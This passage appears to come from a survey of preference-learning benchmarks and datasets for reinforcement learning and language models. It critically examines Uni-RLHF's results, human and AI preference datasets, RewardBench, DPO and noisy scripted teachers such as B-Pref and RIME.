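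Removing answers this way may be the right choice for a benchmark, since the researchers have to define the task somehow, but the remaining labels will understate how much people disagree. Readers can't estimate by how much, because the paper doesn't give the threshold, the proportion of answers removed or how often two workers agreed.

### Crowd and scripted labels on D4RL

The main experiments compare three sources of reward: the true reward, a reward model trained on scripted labels, and one trained on crowd labels. An offline algorithm trains on a D4RL dataset with each reward in turn, and the task's original reward provides the final score.

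Yuan's group used two designs of reward model. The simpler is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network that judges each step separately, and they averaged three of these. The other is a version of the Preference Transformer, which takes earlier steps into account. They combined both with three offline algorithms:

- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those it estimates to be better than usual.
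- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its estimates for actions that the data don't contain.
- TD3+BC maximises estimated return, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions.

They ran each combination of algorithm, reward model and labels with three seeds. The table gives the average scores for each group of tasks.

| Tasks and algorithm | True reward | Scripted, MLP | Crowd, MLP | Scripted, transformer | Crowd, transformer |
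| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuJoCo, IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| MuJoCo, CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| MuJoCo, TD3+BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| Ant mazes, IQL | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| Ant mazes, CQL | 50.7 | 29.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
| Ant mazes, TD3+BC | 19.3 | 28.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| Adroit, IQL | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
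| Adroit, CQL | 2.1 | 42.4 | 40.2 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| Adroit, TD3+BC | 14.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

On the nine MuJoCo datasets (Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah), IQL performed almost the same whether the labels came from crowd workers or a script. With TD3+BC, crowd labels did far worse than scripted ones when the reward model was an MLP (51.9 against 74.8), but better when it was a transformer (71.8 against 63.3). A researcher who tested only one reward model with TD3+BC could therefore conclude that crowd labels are better or worse than scripted ones, depending on the model.

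Some of the difference is noise. On walker2d-medium-expert, TD3+BC with crowd labels and an MLP reward model scored 74.5 with a standard deviation of 59.1, so at least one of the three runs must have scored very low. On walker2d-medium, the same combination scored 26.3, while IQL scored 78.4 with the same labels and type of reward model. The labels must therefore have been of some use, unless IQL could do well without them.

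That is a real possibility, because a trivial reward does about as well as the true one on several of these datasets. Behavioural cloning, which ignores rewards, is a useful substitute for training on a reward of zero, which Yuan's group didn't do. *CORL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022), which describes the software library from which Yuan's group took their algorithms, reports an average of 50.4 for cloning on the same nine datasets. With crowd labels and an MLP, CQL (50.1) and TD3+BC (51.9) did about the same, whereas IQL (73.3) did much better. On the nine Adroit tasks, cloning averages 52.3 in *CORL*, so IQL's 49.3 and 54.1 with crowd labels are no evidence that the labels helped.

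In the ant mazes, cloning averages 17.2, far below IQL's 56 with crowd labels. This gap looks like better evidence, but IQL also scored slightly higher with scripted labels than with the true reward. That is unexpected, because a script that only adds up the mazes' reward should label most pairs as equal. As with Kim's scripted labels, the script may have used the distance to the goal, or IQL may need very little information to do well in these mazes. Training on a constant reward would help settle the question.

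### The authors' summary and the table

The best supported of Yuan and colleagues' three main conclusions is that the transformer is generally better than the MLP with crowd labels. It has the higher average in eight of the nine rows. The exception, IQL on MuJoCo, is due to a single dataset, hopper-medium-replay, where the transformer scored 22.7 and the MLP 87.1.

Second, they conclude that crowd labels match scripted ones in most environments and sometimes improve on them. Crowd labels have the higher average in six of nine rows with the transformer, but in only one with the MLP. For IQL, which they recommend as the most consistent algorithm, crowd labels have the lower average in all six comparisons, though usually by a small margin. They suggest that scripted teachers are short-sighted and people take a more global view. The results don't consistently support this, and people saw the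 same short clips as the scripted teachers.

The poster makes a stronger claim, that IQL performs as well with crowd labels as with the true reward. This is roughly correct in the ant mazes. On MuJoCo, however, IQL with crowd labels scored 8 points lower with the MLP and 12 points lower with the transformer, and the MLP version scored lower on all nine datasets.

### Copied scores in the true-reward column

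For Walker2d, the ICLR paper reports the same true-reward scores for IQL and TD3+BC, including the standard deviations: 80.91 ± 3.17, 82.15 ± 3.03 and 111.72 ± 0.86. Two different algorithms wouldn't match this exactly by chance, and the paper doesn't comment on the match.

Tarasov and colleagues report exactly these numbers for IQL on the three datasets, but 82.71, 85.62 and 110.03 for TD3+BC. The nine TD3+BC scores printed in the Uni-RLHF paper average 76.05, but the paper gives 76.45, which is the average you get using the library's three TD3+BC scores instead. Somebody apparently pasted IQL's results into the TD3+BC column after calculating the average, so the error doesn't affect the summary.

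The match also shows that Yuan's group took their true-reward scores from published results instead of training those agents again. The library used four seeds, and Yuan's group used three for the learned rewards. Reusing published scores saves computing time and is common practice, but any unnoticed difference in software or settings would look like an effect of the labels.

The Adroit results for CQL show how misleading this can be. The average is 2.1 with the true reward and about 40 with crowd labels, but the true-reward average is low because CQL failed in the library's experiments. It scored −1.41 on pen-expert, where cloning scored 109.65. Tarasov's group warn that CQL is extremely sensitive to its settings. The learned rewards avoided this failure equally well whether the labels were crowdsourced or scripted.

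### Atari and driving

For Atari, Yuan's group trained a version of CQL on data from partly trained agents. They avoided expert data because an agent could have done well just by imitating it.

| Game | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boxing | 78.2 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| Breakout | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Enduro | 196.9 | 189.5 | 191.5 |
| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
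| Q*bert | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |

Crowd labels did better in all five games, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the lead is much smaller than the variation between runs. The difference is clearest in Breakout, possibly because many two-second clips contain no points. A program that adds up the score has to rate two such clips equal, whereas a person can see whether the paddle is about to reach the ball. Even so, the agent trained on crowd labels scored less than half as much as the one trained on the true reward, so the paper's description of the results as comparable doesn't fit this game.

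The driving experiments use SMARTS, a traffic simulator. Its reward function took several rounds of adjustment to write and has eight terms, including +20 for reaching the destination, −40 for a collision and −1 for changing lanes. The researchers trained IQL and counted how often the car completed the journey, a measure that doesn't depend on these weights.

| Scenario | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
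| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruising on a straight road | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Left turn at a crossing | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Other cars cutting in | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| Average | 70% | 63% | 71% |

The advantage of crowd labels over the hand-written reward comes entirely from the left turn, since the labels did worse in the other two scenarios. The result is still encouraging, because workers who knew nothing about RL supplied enough information to match a formula that took experts several attempts.

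Yuan's group also describe the crowd-trained cars as more conservative. They were slower when cruising, at 12.6 metres per second against 13.7, but slightly faster in the other two scenarios. The comparison again omits behavioural cloning. Of the 1,000 recorded journeys for each scenario, 800 came from an agent that succeeded 40 to 80 per cent of the time and 200 from one that succeeded at least 95 per cent. Copying these journeys might produce a success rate in the same range.

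### APReL and RLHF-Blender

Two other tools standardise parts of the process without providing a dataset. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) is a library that focuses on choosing which questions to ask. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the lane, and updates a probability distribution over the weights after each answer.

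A comparison conveys at most one bit of information, so the choice of question matters a lot. One method in the library selects pairs for which both answers are equally likely, but these are often nearly identical clips that people can't tell apart. Another maximises mutual information, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights. This avoids questions that a person could only answer by guessing. The library can also choose several questions at once, but it must then ensure that they differ, because the highest-ranked ones tend to be near-copies of one another.

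These calculations require the reward to be a weighted sum of features, which someone has to supply. Uni-RLHF's neural reward models can learn directly from images, but its samplers are cruder.

*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) presents an annotation interface built at about the same time as Uni-RLHF. Both systems support five types of feedback, but they share only ratings and comparisons. RLHF-Blender's other three are corrections, demonstrations and descriptions of desirable features. Its standard record includes when each answer was given and by whom, which the formats in the Uni-RLHF paper leave out. Researchers need this information to find out whether people tire or change their standards, or whether two groups of workers want different things.

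Yuan and colleagues object that RLHF-Blender was hard to extend to more environments and that nobody had yet tested it in a user study. But its designers intended it for experiments on how people give feedback, and its more detailed records are useful for that. The two systems appeared within a year of each other with different standard formats, so somebody would have had to reconcile them to produce a shared one.

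### Multi-type feedback in 2025 and 2026

The closest successor in scope comes from Metz and colleagues, who studied six types of feedback in ten environments in 2025. All of the feedback is simulated. For each type and environment, a program labelled 10,000 clips or groups of similar situations, using the true reward and several well-trained agents:

- For ratings, it sorted the clips' returns into ten bands.
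- For comparisons, it picked the clip with the higher return and left out pairs that were too close.
- For demonstrations and corrections, it let the best trained agent act from a saved starting point. It kept a correction only if the result was better than the original clip.
- For descriptions, it grouped similar states and actions and attached the average true reward to each group. A sixth type compares two such groups.

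Agents trained on descriptions or comparisons of descriptions generally performed best, and descriptions were also the least affected by added noise. Metz's group conclude that comparisons may not deserve their reputation as the best form of feedback. But the simulated descriptions contain the average true reward for 10,000 kinds of situation, far more than a person could provide about a robot's joint angles, and the group acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult. Averaging the reward models for all six types of feedback matched the best single type on HalfCheetah, but did no better than the average type on Walker2d.

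More recent methods combine several types of feedback in one model. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats demonstrations, comparisons and corrections as choices between courses of action. A correction means the new version is better than the old one, and a demonstration by a perfect expert means no alternative is better. In principle, a dataset could then store all three as comparisons, although it would no longer show whether a person had demonstrated a behaviour or judged one.

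*MAVRL* (2026) learns from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals. Its experiments illustrate that a shared dataset would also need a way to decide what counts as the same amount of feedback across types. In its grid worlds, the learner gets 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stop signals and one demonstration, and a ranking of feedback types would depend on those numbers. It might be fairer to compare types by how many minutes of a person's time each takes, which can't be measured with simulated feedback.

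In the same period, Kharyal and colleagues released ratings from a user study on two robotic tasks, far fewer than Uni-RLHF covers. Their method takes one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by predicted return, and penalises the reward model when the ranks differ from the grades. It outperformed the earlier rating method, even though the participants varied substantially. Other researchers can use the public ratings to study differences between participants, among other things, but the dataset covers only one type of feedback.

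### Reuse of the labels

The main purpose of Uni-RLHF was reuse, and its accompanying code, *Clean-Offline-RLHF* (2024), makes this fairly easy. The code includes processed crowd and scripted labels, and researchers can switch between them with one setting.

At least one later project has used the data as intended. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a new kind of reward model on Uni-RLHF's crowd and scripted labels for the MuJoCo and Adroit tasks. It compares the results with those of DTR, another recent method, on the same crowd labels. Because both methods use the same questions and answers, differences in their results can't come from the annotators.

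Other groups have kept to older and smaller sets. In 2025, Rajaram and colleagues used labels that Kim's group had provided themselves, and a similar expert-labelled set for kitchen tasks. In 2026, Luu and colleagues also took their D4RL pairs from Kim's collection but replaced most of the human answers with scripted ones. Reusing labels makes results easier to compare with earlier papers, which may explain why a larger crowd dataset hasn't displaced the older sets. But it leaves the field with two sets of human labels for the same recordings. On hopper-medium-replay, Kim's set has 500 expert answers about 100-step clips, and Uni-RLHF's has 2,000 crowd answers about 200-step clips. If two reward models get different scores on this task, a reader has to check which labels each one used before drawing conclusions about the models.

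## Preference datasets for language models

A simulator can score a policy trained on Hopper, whichever labels the researcher used. Language-model researchers usually have no such score, because nobody has written a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply. They have still built up much more shared preference data, first from people and later mostly from other language models.

### A prompt and two answers

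A typical record contains a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

In RL terms, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the state and the whole answer can count as a single action that ends the episode. There is nothing to explore and no robot that can fall over, so the environment can't reveal the goal as it does in Hopper. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Researchers usually fit it with the same Bradley-Terry formula they use for clips of robots.

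Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this approach at OpenAI to train models that summarise Reddit posts. Their RL algorithm maximised

reward = reward model's score − β × log(answer's probability under the new model / its probability under the original model)

The second term penalises the model for moving away from the original model. If β is 0.05, an answer that has become 100 times as probable loses 0.23. Without the penalty, the model could move towards answers unlike any the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores mean little.

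The group had to ask people again to find out whether the training had worked. In 61 per cent of comparisons, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those written by Reddit users. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Some of the advantage came from longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the feedback-trained models' figures by about 5 percentage points.

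### The main public datasets

In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers had preferred summaries that the researchers considered poor. Stiennon's group therefore trained its contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work throughout. The contractors agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. The group then released 64,832 comparisons. (*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) puts the dataset at 92,000.)

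*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's dataset, known as HH-RLHF. Anthropic left more to its workers' judgement, mostly letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. For the helpfulness data, workers asked a model for help and picked the better of two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. Bai's group had benefited from the summarisation data and hoped that releasing such datasets would become standard practice.

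| Dataset | Size | Source of the labels | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarisation comparisons | 64,832 pairs | trained contractors | a reward for summaries |
| HH-RLHF | over 140,000 pairs | crowd workers | helpful and harmless assistants |
| SHP | about 385,000 pairs | votes by Reddit users | preference data without paid labelling |
| HelpSteer | about 37,000 answers | paid annotators | separate ratings for five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity |
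| UltraFeedback | about 64,000 prompts with four answers each | GPT-4 | varied training data at low cost |
| PRISM | about 8,000 conversations with 21 models | 1,500 people in 75 countries | studying how preferences differ between people |

Unlike the others, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) has answers that people wrote as well as judged. It pairs two replies to the same Reddit post and labels the one with more votes as preferred, provided that it was posted later, since an earlier reply could get more votes simply because more people had seen it.

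Few groups can afford to collect their own human labels. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports spending $40,000 on written feedback, comparisons and evaluations for about 6,400 Reddit posts, or roughly $6 a post. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a commercial contract of about $500,000 as small, and notes that standard terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data. As of 2026, he knows of no open model released with all its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. The largest recent human datasets he lists are NVIDIA's successors to HelpSteer.

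### From human to AI labels

*Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a language model's. UltraFeedback is a public dataset of AI feedback, containing answers from a range of models, each graded by GPT-4. Researchers typically turn the grades into preference pairs by matching the highest-graded answer with a random lower-graded one.

In a worked budget, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assumes 50 cents for a careful human label and 5 cents for one from a language model. At those prices, the 270,000 GPT-4o labels in the popular Tulu 3 mixture would cost $13,500 instead of $135,000. AI labelling is also faster. Lambert stresses that preference data work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, and a team can have an AI judge label its own model's latest answers without waiting weeks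 for a contractor.

AI labels lose information about people. If GPT-4 chooses a cautious answer, the label doesn't show how many people would have agreed, or which people. PRISM, by contrast, records each participant's background along with their ratings, so that researchers can compare groups.

Both AI and human labels can be biased. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes how reward models learn to favour long or flattering answers because the preferred answers in the training data tend to be long or flattering. People's tastes can produce both patterns, so going back to human labels might not remove them.

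### RewardBench and its successor

Until 2024, researchers mostly tested a reward model on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on. People disagree about those pairs so often that accuracy reaches at most 60 to 70 per cent, and newer datasets such as UltraFeedback had no test pairs. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) therefore assembled *RewardBench*, a set of 2,985 prompts for which one answer is better than the other for a reason that can be checked. In a typical coding item, one program is correct and the other has a bug.

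The reward model scores the two answers separately and wins the item if the better one gets the higher score. Accuracy is the percentage of wins, so guessing gives 50. The final score averages four areas (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) with the older test sets, which count half. ArmoRM, the highest-scoring open model in the group's published results, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 in the four areas and 74.3 on the older sets, which gives

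(96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0

Scores soon passed 90, which left little room to tell good models apart. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by giving each prompt one right answer and three wrong ones. One prompt asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27, 73 and 80 degrees. The right answer is acute and scalene, and all three wrong answers say obtuse. The reward model must score the right answer highest, so guessing gives 25 per cent. A model that ranks 80 per cent of pairs correctly would get only about 51 per cent of these items right if its mistakes were independent, since 0.8³ is about 0.51.

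The 1,865 items also include questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, without scoring red much higher than green. Most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which makes it less likely that a reward model was trained on them. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the benchmark's first version.

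Some items in RewardBench 2 have no checkable answer. For example, it counts refusal as the correct response to a request for instructions on building a homemade tattoo gun, a policy decision that some users would dispute. The benchmark was still in use in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested language models as judges on it, leaving out the questions with several right answers.

### From benchmark score to trained model

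A reward model is useful only if training with it produces a better language model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether nine reward models that had done well on RewardBench met this standard. Each reward model ranked 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on pairs drawn from each model's rankings. They put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and collected 12,190 votes.

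The copies' ratings ranged from 1,172 to 1,216, a gap that corresponds to the best copy winning about 56 per cent of votes against the worst. The untrained Llama was rated 1,178, so four of the nine reward models had produced no improvement. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these ratings, while the group's benchmark, PPE, reached a correlation of 0.77. The best predictor was accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 Arena votes.

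Nine models are too few to support a firm conclusion, especially since Frick's group computed dozens of correlations and highlighted the strongest. Choosing only high-scoring models also makes any benchmark look less predictive, much as height predicts little among professional basketball players. Votes from Chatbot Arena also have an advantage in predicting other votes from the same platform.

Malik and colleagues examined two uses of a reward model. The first is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance on seven tasks when the reward model chose from 16 answers. This is encouraging, but the benchmark's own task, picking the best of four answers, is almost the same.

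For RL training the link was much weaker. The group trained the same language model with 17 reward models, using PPO, the standard RL algorithm for this. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but all those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 did about equally well if they came from the same model family as the policy and had learned from similar prompts. Some of the top scorers came from a different family and barely helped. Malik's group recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model, instead of downloading the highest scorer.

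### Comparing the datasets

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) proposed comparing preference datasets by how much extra data helps, how much wrong labels hurt, and how different the two answers in each pair are. They trained reward models of several sizes on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes and SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

Training reward models on more data usually improved their performance on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but often not on RewardBench. UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety, regardless of the number of examples. Training on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF could give better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Pairs with very different answers were more useful than random pairs only for the smallest reward model, which had 350 million parameters.

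After Shen and colleagues swapped 30 per cent of the labels, reward models kept between 79 and 95 per cent of their accuracy. These figures can make the models seem more robust than they are, because guessing gets half the pairs right. A model that started at 70 per cent accuracy and kept 79 per cent of it would be at about 55 per cent, only slightly better than guessing.

Accuracy can also stay the same while the reward model gets worse. Suppose that people prefer answer A to B 80 per cent of the time. With 30 per cent of labels swapped, A wins

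0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

of the time. A reward model that fits these labels still ranks A first, but the gap between the two rewards shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49. Shen's group did see predictions move towards 50 per cent as they added noise. An RL algorithm uses the size of the gap as well as its direction, so robust accuracy doesn't guarantee robust training, and they didn't train any policies to check.

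In July 2025, Liu's group at Skywork AI published a much broader comparison. They trained one reward model on each of 39 public datasets, using the same recipe, and averaged each model's accuracy over seven benchmarks, including both versions of RewardBench and PPE. The averages ranged from 44.8 to 69.4. The table lists some of these, with accuracy on PPE's Arena votes in the last column.

| Training data | Source of the labels | Average | Arena votes |
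| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 1B mixture (highest average) | mostly AI | 69.4 | 63.1 |
| All the datasets combined | mixed | 68.9 | 65.5 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 68.8 | 64.4 |
| HelpSteer3 | human annotators | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | human annotators | 63.6 | 61.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, 55,000 votes | website users | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | website users | 61.7 | 69.4 |
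| HH-RLHF, harmless part | crowd workers | 44.8 | 41.9 |

The two sets of Arena votes rank 29th and joint 30th by average score, but second and first at predicting Arena votes. Most of the other benchmarks test whether an answer is correct, safe or free of stylistic tricks, which people don't necessarily check when they vote for the reply they like better. A developer who wants a popular chatbot should therefore read this table differently from one who wants a reliable maths tutor.

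The poor result in the last row covers only the harmlessness data in HH-RLHF, not the whole dataset. Bai and colleagues had already found in 2022 that a reward model trained mainly on one half of the data, helpfulness or harmlessness, did much worse than chance on the other. They trained on both because a model can be harmless by refusing requests, but refusing makes it less helpful.

Small differences between the top datasets mean little. Nine of the 39 datasets are within 0.9 points of the best, and in another experiment, Liu's group found that three similar samples of data gave average scores up to 0.6 points apart. The comparison can't isolate the effect of human labels, because the datasets differ in size, prompts and the models that wrote the answers. But HelpSteer3's score of 68.2 suggests that human labels don't in themselves make a dataset worse.

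The same group's dataset is better evidence of how AI labels fall short of human ones. The group pooled 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. In an early round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by only 0.1, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. After eight rounds, the version with human guidance averaged 83, and the one without it averaged about 74.

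The benefit of human annotation came mostly from careful checking with good tools, which ordinary crowd labelling doesn't include. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4. With notes on what to look for, the gain was 1.1, and with search engines and AI assistants as well, it was 3.2.

### DPO and Zephyr

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or any RL. It starts from the penalised reward that Stiennon's group used. For a given reward r, the model that maximises it has a known form:

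new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model itself:

r = β log(new probability / original probability) + β log Z

Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so Z cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on how probable the language model finds the two answers:

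loss = −log σ(β log(new/original, preferred answer) − β log(new/original, rejected answer))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred answer has become 148 times as probable and the rejected one 148 times less probable. The difference is 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1, and the model's implied probability of the observed preference is 0.73. Ordinary training on the pairs then pushes this figure up.

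DPO suits public datasets unusually well because it can learn from a file of existing answers, much as offline RL learns from recordings, whereas PPO has to generate new answers throughout training. Rafailov's group tested DPO on the public summarisation comparisons and on HH-RLHF.

In October 2023, a team at the company Hugging Face released Zephyr, the model that made DPO popular. The team took Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained it to imitate chatbot conversations and then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback. No person labelled any answers for the project. Zephyr scored higher on MT-Bench, a chat test, than Llama 2's chat model with 70 billion parameters, for which Meta had bought a large amount of human preference data. But GPT-4 grades MT-Bench and had also labelled UltraFeedback, so some of Zephyr's success may have come from learning to write the kind of answers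 GPT-4 rates highly.

The timing suggests that UltraFeedback contributed to DPO's best-known success, which came within weeks of the dataset's release. DPO had been public since May, and human preference data had been available for longer. But Mistral 7B had also appeared that September, and a strong open model would have made almost any training method look better.

Lambert and colleagues attribute the large number of DPO models by early 2024 to the method's simplicity. PPO, as Stiennon's group ran it, needs four networks: the policy, the original model, the reward model and a network that predicts future reward. DPO needs only the first two, so it takes less compute and has fewer settings to get wrong. UltraFeedback alone can't explain why developers chose DPO, because they could also have used it to train a reward model for PPO, as its creators did.

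Better results are a less likely reason. In experiments by Malik's group, the starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a DPO version trained on the same preference data averaged 60.3. The best PPO version scored higher still, though it was chosen from runs with many reward models and settings. DPO models also did poorly when used as reward models on the older human test sets in RewardBench, where the large Tulu 2 DPO 70B scored 52.8 and the best conventional reward models scored about 74.

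The most plausible explanation is that public data made it possible for small teams to try preference training, and they chose DPO because it required few resources. A cleaner test would need a period when only one of these factors changed, but models, data and software were all improving together in late 2023.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, language models have a true reward. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. Developers now use these checks as the reward in RL, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs no preference labels.

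Preference data can also come from checks instead of human judgements. A correct solution becomes the preferred answer and an incorrect one becomes the rejected answer. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". A developer can generate one poem with the "g" rule in the prompt and one without it, then record the first as better.

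This has narrowed the role of preference data by 2026 but not ended it. Liu and colleagues argue that simple rules can't capture people's more complex preferences, which leaves preference data for matters such as tone, helpfulness and when to refuse. According to Lambert, developers now also pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the preference data behind their latest models comes from people rather than AI.

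## How benchmarks affected the choice of methods for control

Public preference data probably helped DPO spread among small teams working on language models. Control research, meaning work on robots, simulated bodies and games, has far less shared human feedback, so benchmarks may have affected it less. They could influence the choice of methods in three ways:

- A benchmark supplies a default baseline, the method that newcomers extend and try to beat.
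- It fixes which problem counts, since researchers tend to work on whatever it can score.
- It makes some methods cheap to test, and those methods then get more attention.

Each of these would make later papers resemble the benchmark. But papers can resemble each other for other reasons, such as a group reusing its own code, so it matters which group borrowed what.

### PEBBLE as the default baseline

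Several later methods built on PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm that explores before requesting feedback and relabels its old experience. SURF (Jongjin Park and colleagues, 2022) treats the reward model's confident predictions as extra labels. RUNE (Xinran Liang and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent a bonus where several copies of the reward model disagree. MRN (Runze Liu and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the reward model so that the agent's estimates of future reward also fit the teacher's answers. All three were designed to learn more from fewer answers, and their main experiments used scripted teachers that always preferred the clip with the higher return.

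SURF and RUNE are weak evidence that a benchmark changed the field. Kimin Lee and Pieter Abbeel co-wrote both, as well as PEBBLE and *B-Pref*, so these papers may only show one group continuing its own work. MRN and two later projects from other groups are better evidence. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) built on PEBBLE, kept most of its settings and compared the resulting method with PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and MRN. Cao and colleagues (2025) also built on PEBBLE and copied its schedule for asking questions.

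Papers that used the same task didn't all use the same amount of feedback. To teach a robot arm to press a button, Cao and colleagues used 2,000 questions when they extended SURF and 100 when they extended MRN, following each method's original paper. Cheng and colleagues used 10,000 to 20,000 on the same task. A reader who knows only that a method "beat PEBBLE at button pressing" therefore knows little about how much feedback a person would have had to give.

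### Noise as random mistakes

*B-Pref* had more influence on what researchers mean by noisy feedback. Cheng and colleagues concentrated on its Mistake teacher, which reverses a fixed share of answers at random, because earlier results had shown that it did the most damage. Their method assumes that most answers are right and looks for the odd ones out:

1. For each answer, the software computes −ln p, where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the clip the teacher chose. Surprising answers get high numbers.
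2. The reward model trains on answers below a threshold, which is lenient at first and tightens during training.
3. If the number exceeds 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, the software reverses the answer. This happens when p is below 1 in 1,000.

Changing the teacher also changed which older method looked best. The table shows returns for the walking tasks and success rates in per cent for the robot arm. The "mistaken" columns average results across five error rates of up to 30 per cent.

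| Task | PEBBLE, perfect teacher | MRN, perfect teacher | PEBBLE, mistaken teacher | MRN, mistaken teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-legged walking | 877 | 914 | 692 | 537 |
| Four-legged walking | 620 | 683 | 209 | 140 |
| Pressing a button | 100 | 100 | 50 | 43 |
| Hammering a nail | 37 | 67 | 26 | 6 |

With a perfect teacher, MRN did at least as well as PEBBLE on all four tasks. With a teacher that made mistakes, it did worse than PEBBLE on all four, and on the two other tasks in the paper. SURF and RUNE also did worse than PEBBLE on every task. The hammering scores varied by about 40 points between runs, so that gap alone is weak evidence, but the pattern is consistent across tasks. Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods designed to save on feedback came to depend too heavily on its quality. *B-Pref*'s noisy teachers were useful to the field because a benchmark of perfect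 teachers would have hidden this dependence.

It is less clear that methods for removing random mistakes suit real people. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach Hopper to do backflips, and told them only the goal. Nearly 40 per cent of their answers disagreed with a backflip reward that experts had written, yet the agent learned consecutive backflips from 100 answers. In the simulated tests, a 30 per cent rate of random mistakes nearly halved the return for two-legged walking, even with 500 answers. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that many of the students' "errors" came from choices between similar options or reflected a consistent taste, neither of which the Mistake teacher imitates. Cheng and colleagues recommend studying how *B-Pref*'s noise differs from that of real people.

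Scripted teachers also made this kind of research practical. The main experiments in *RIME* cover five preference-based algorithms, six tasks and five error rates, with ten runs of each combination. With the paper's feedback budgets, those 1,500 runs needed about 19 million answers. At three to five seconds per answer, people would have needed 16,000 to 27,000 hours. A group using human teachers could have tested only a tiny part of this, and reviewers who expect ten runs and four baselines would probably have considered its experiments insufficient.

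### The D4RL line

Researchers developed offline methods around the human labels that Kim's group collected for the Preference Transformer in 2023. Later that year, Gaon An and colleagues added labels for two kitchen tasks, along with DPPO, a method that learns a policy from preferences without a reward model.

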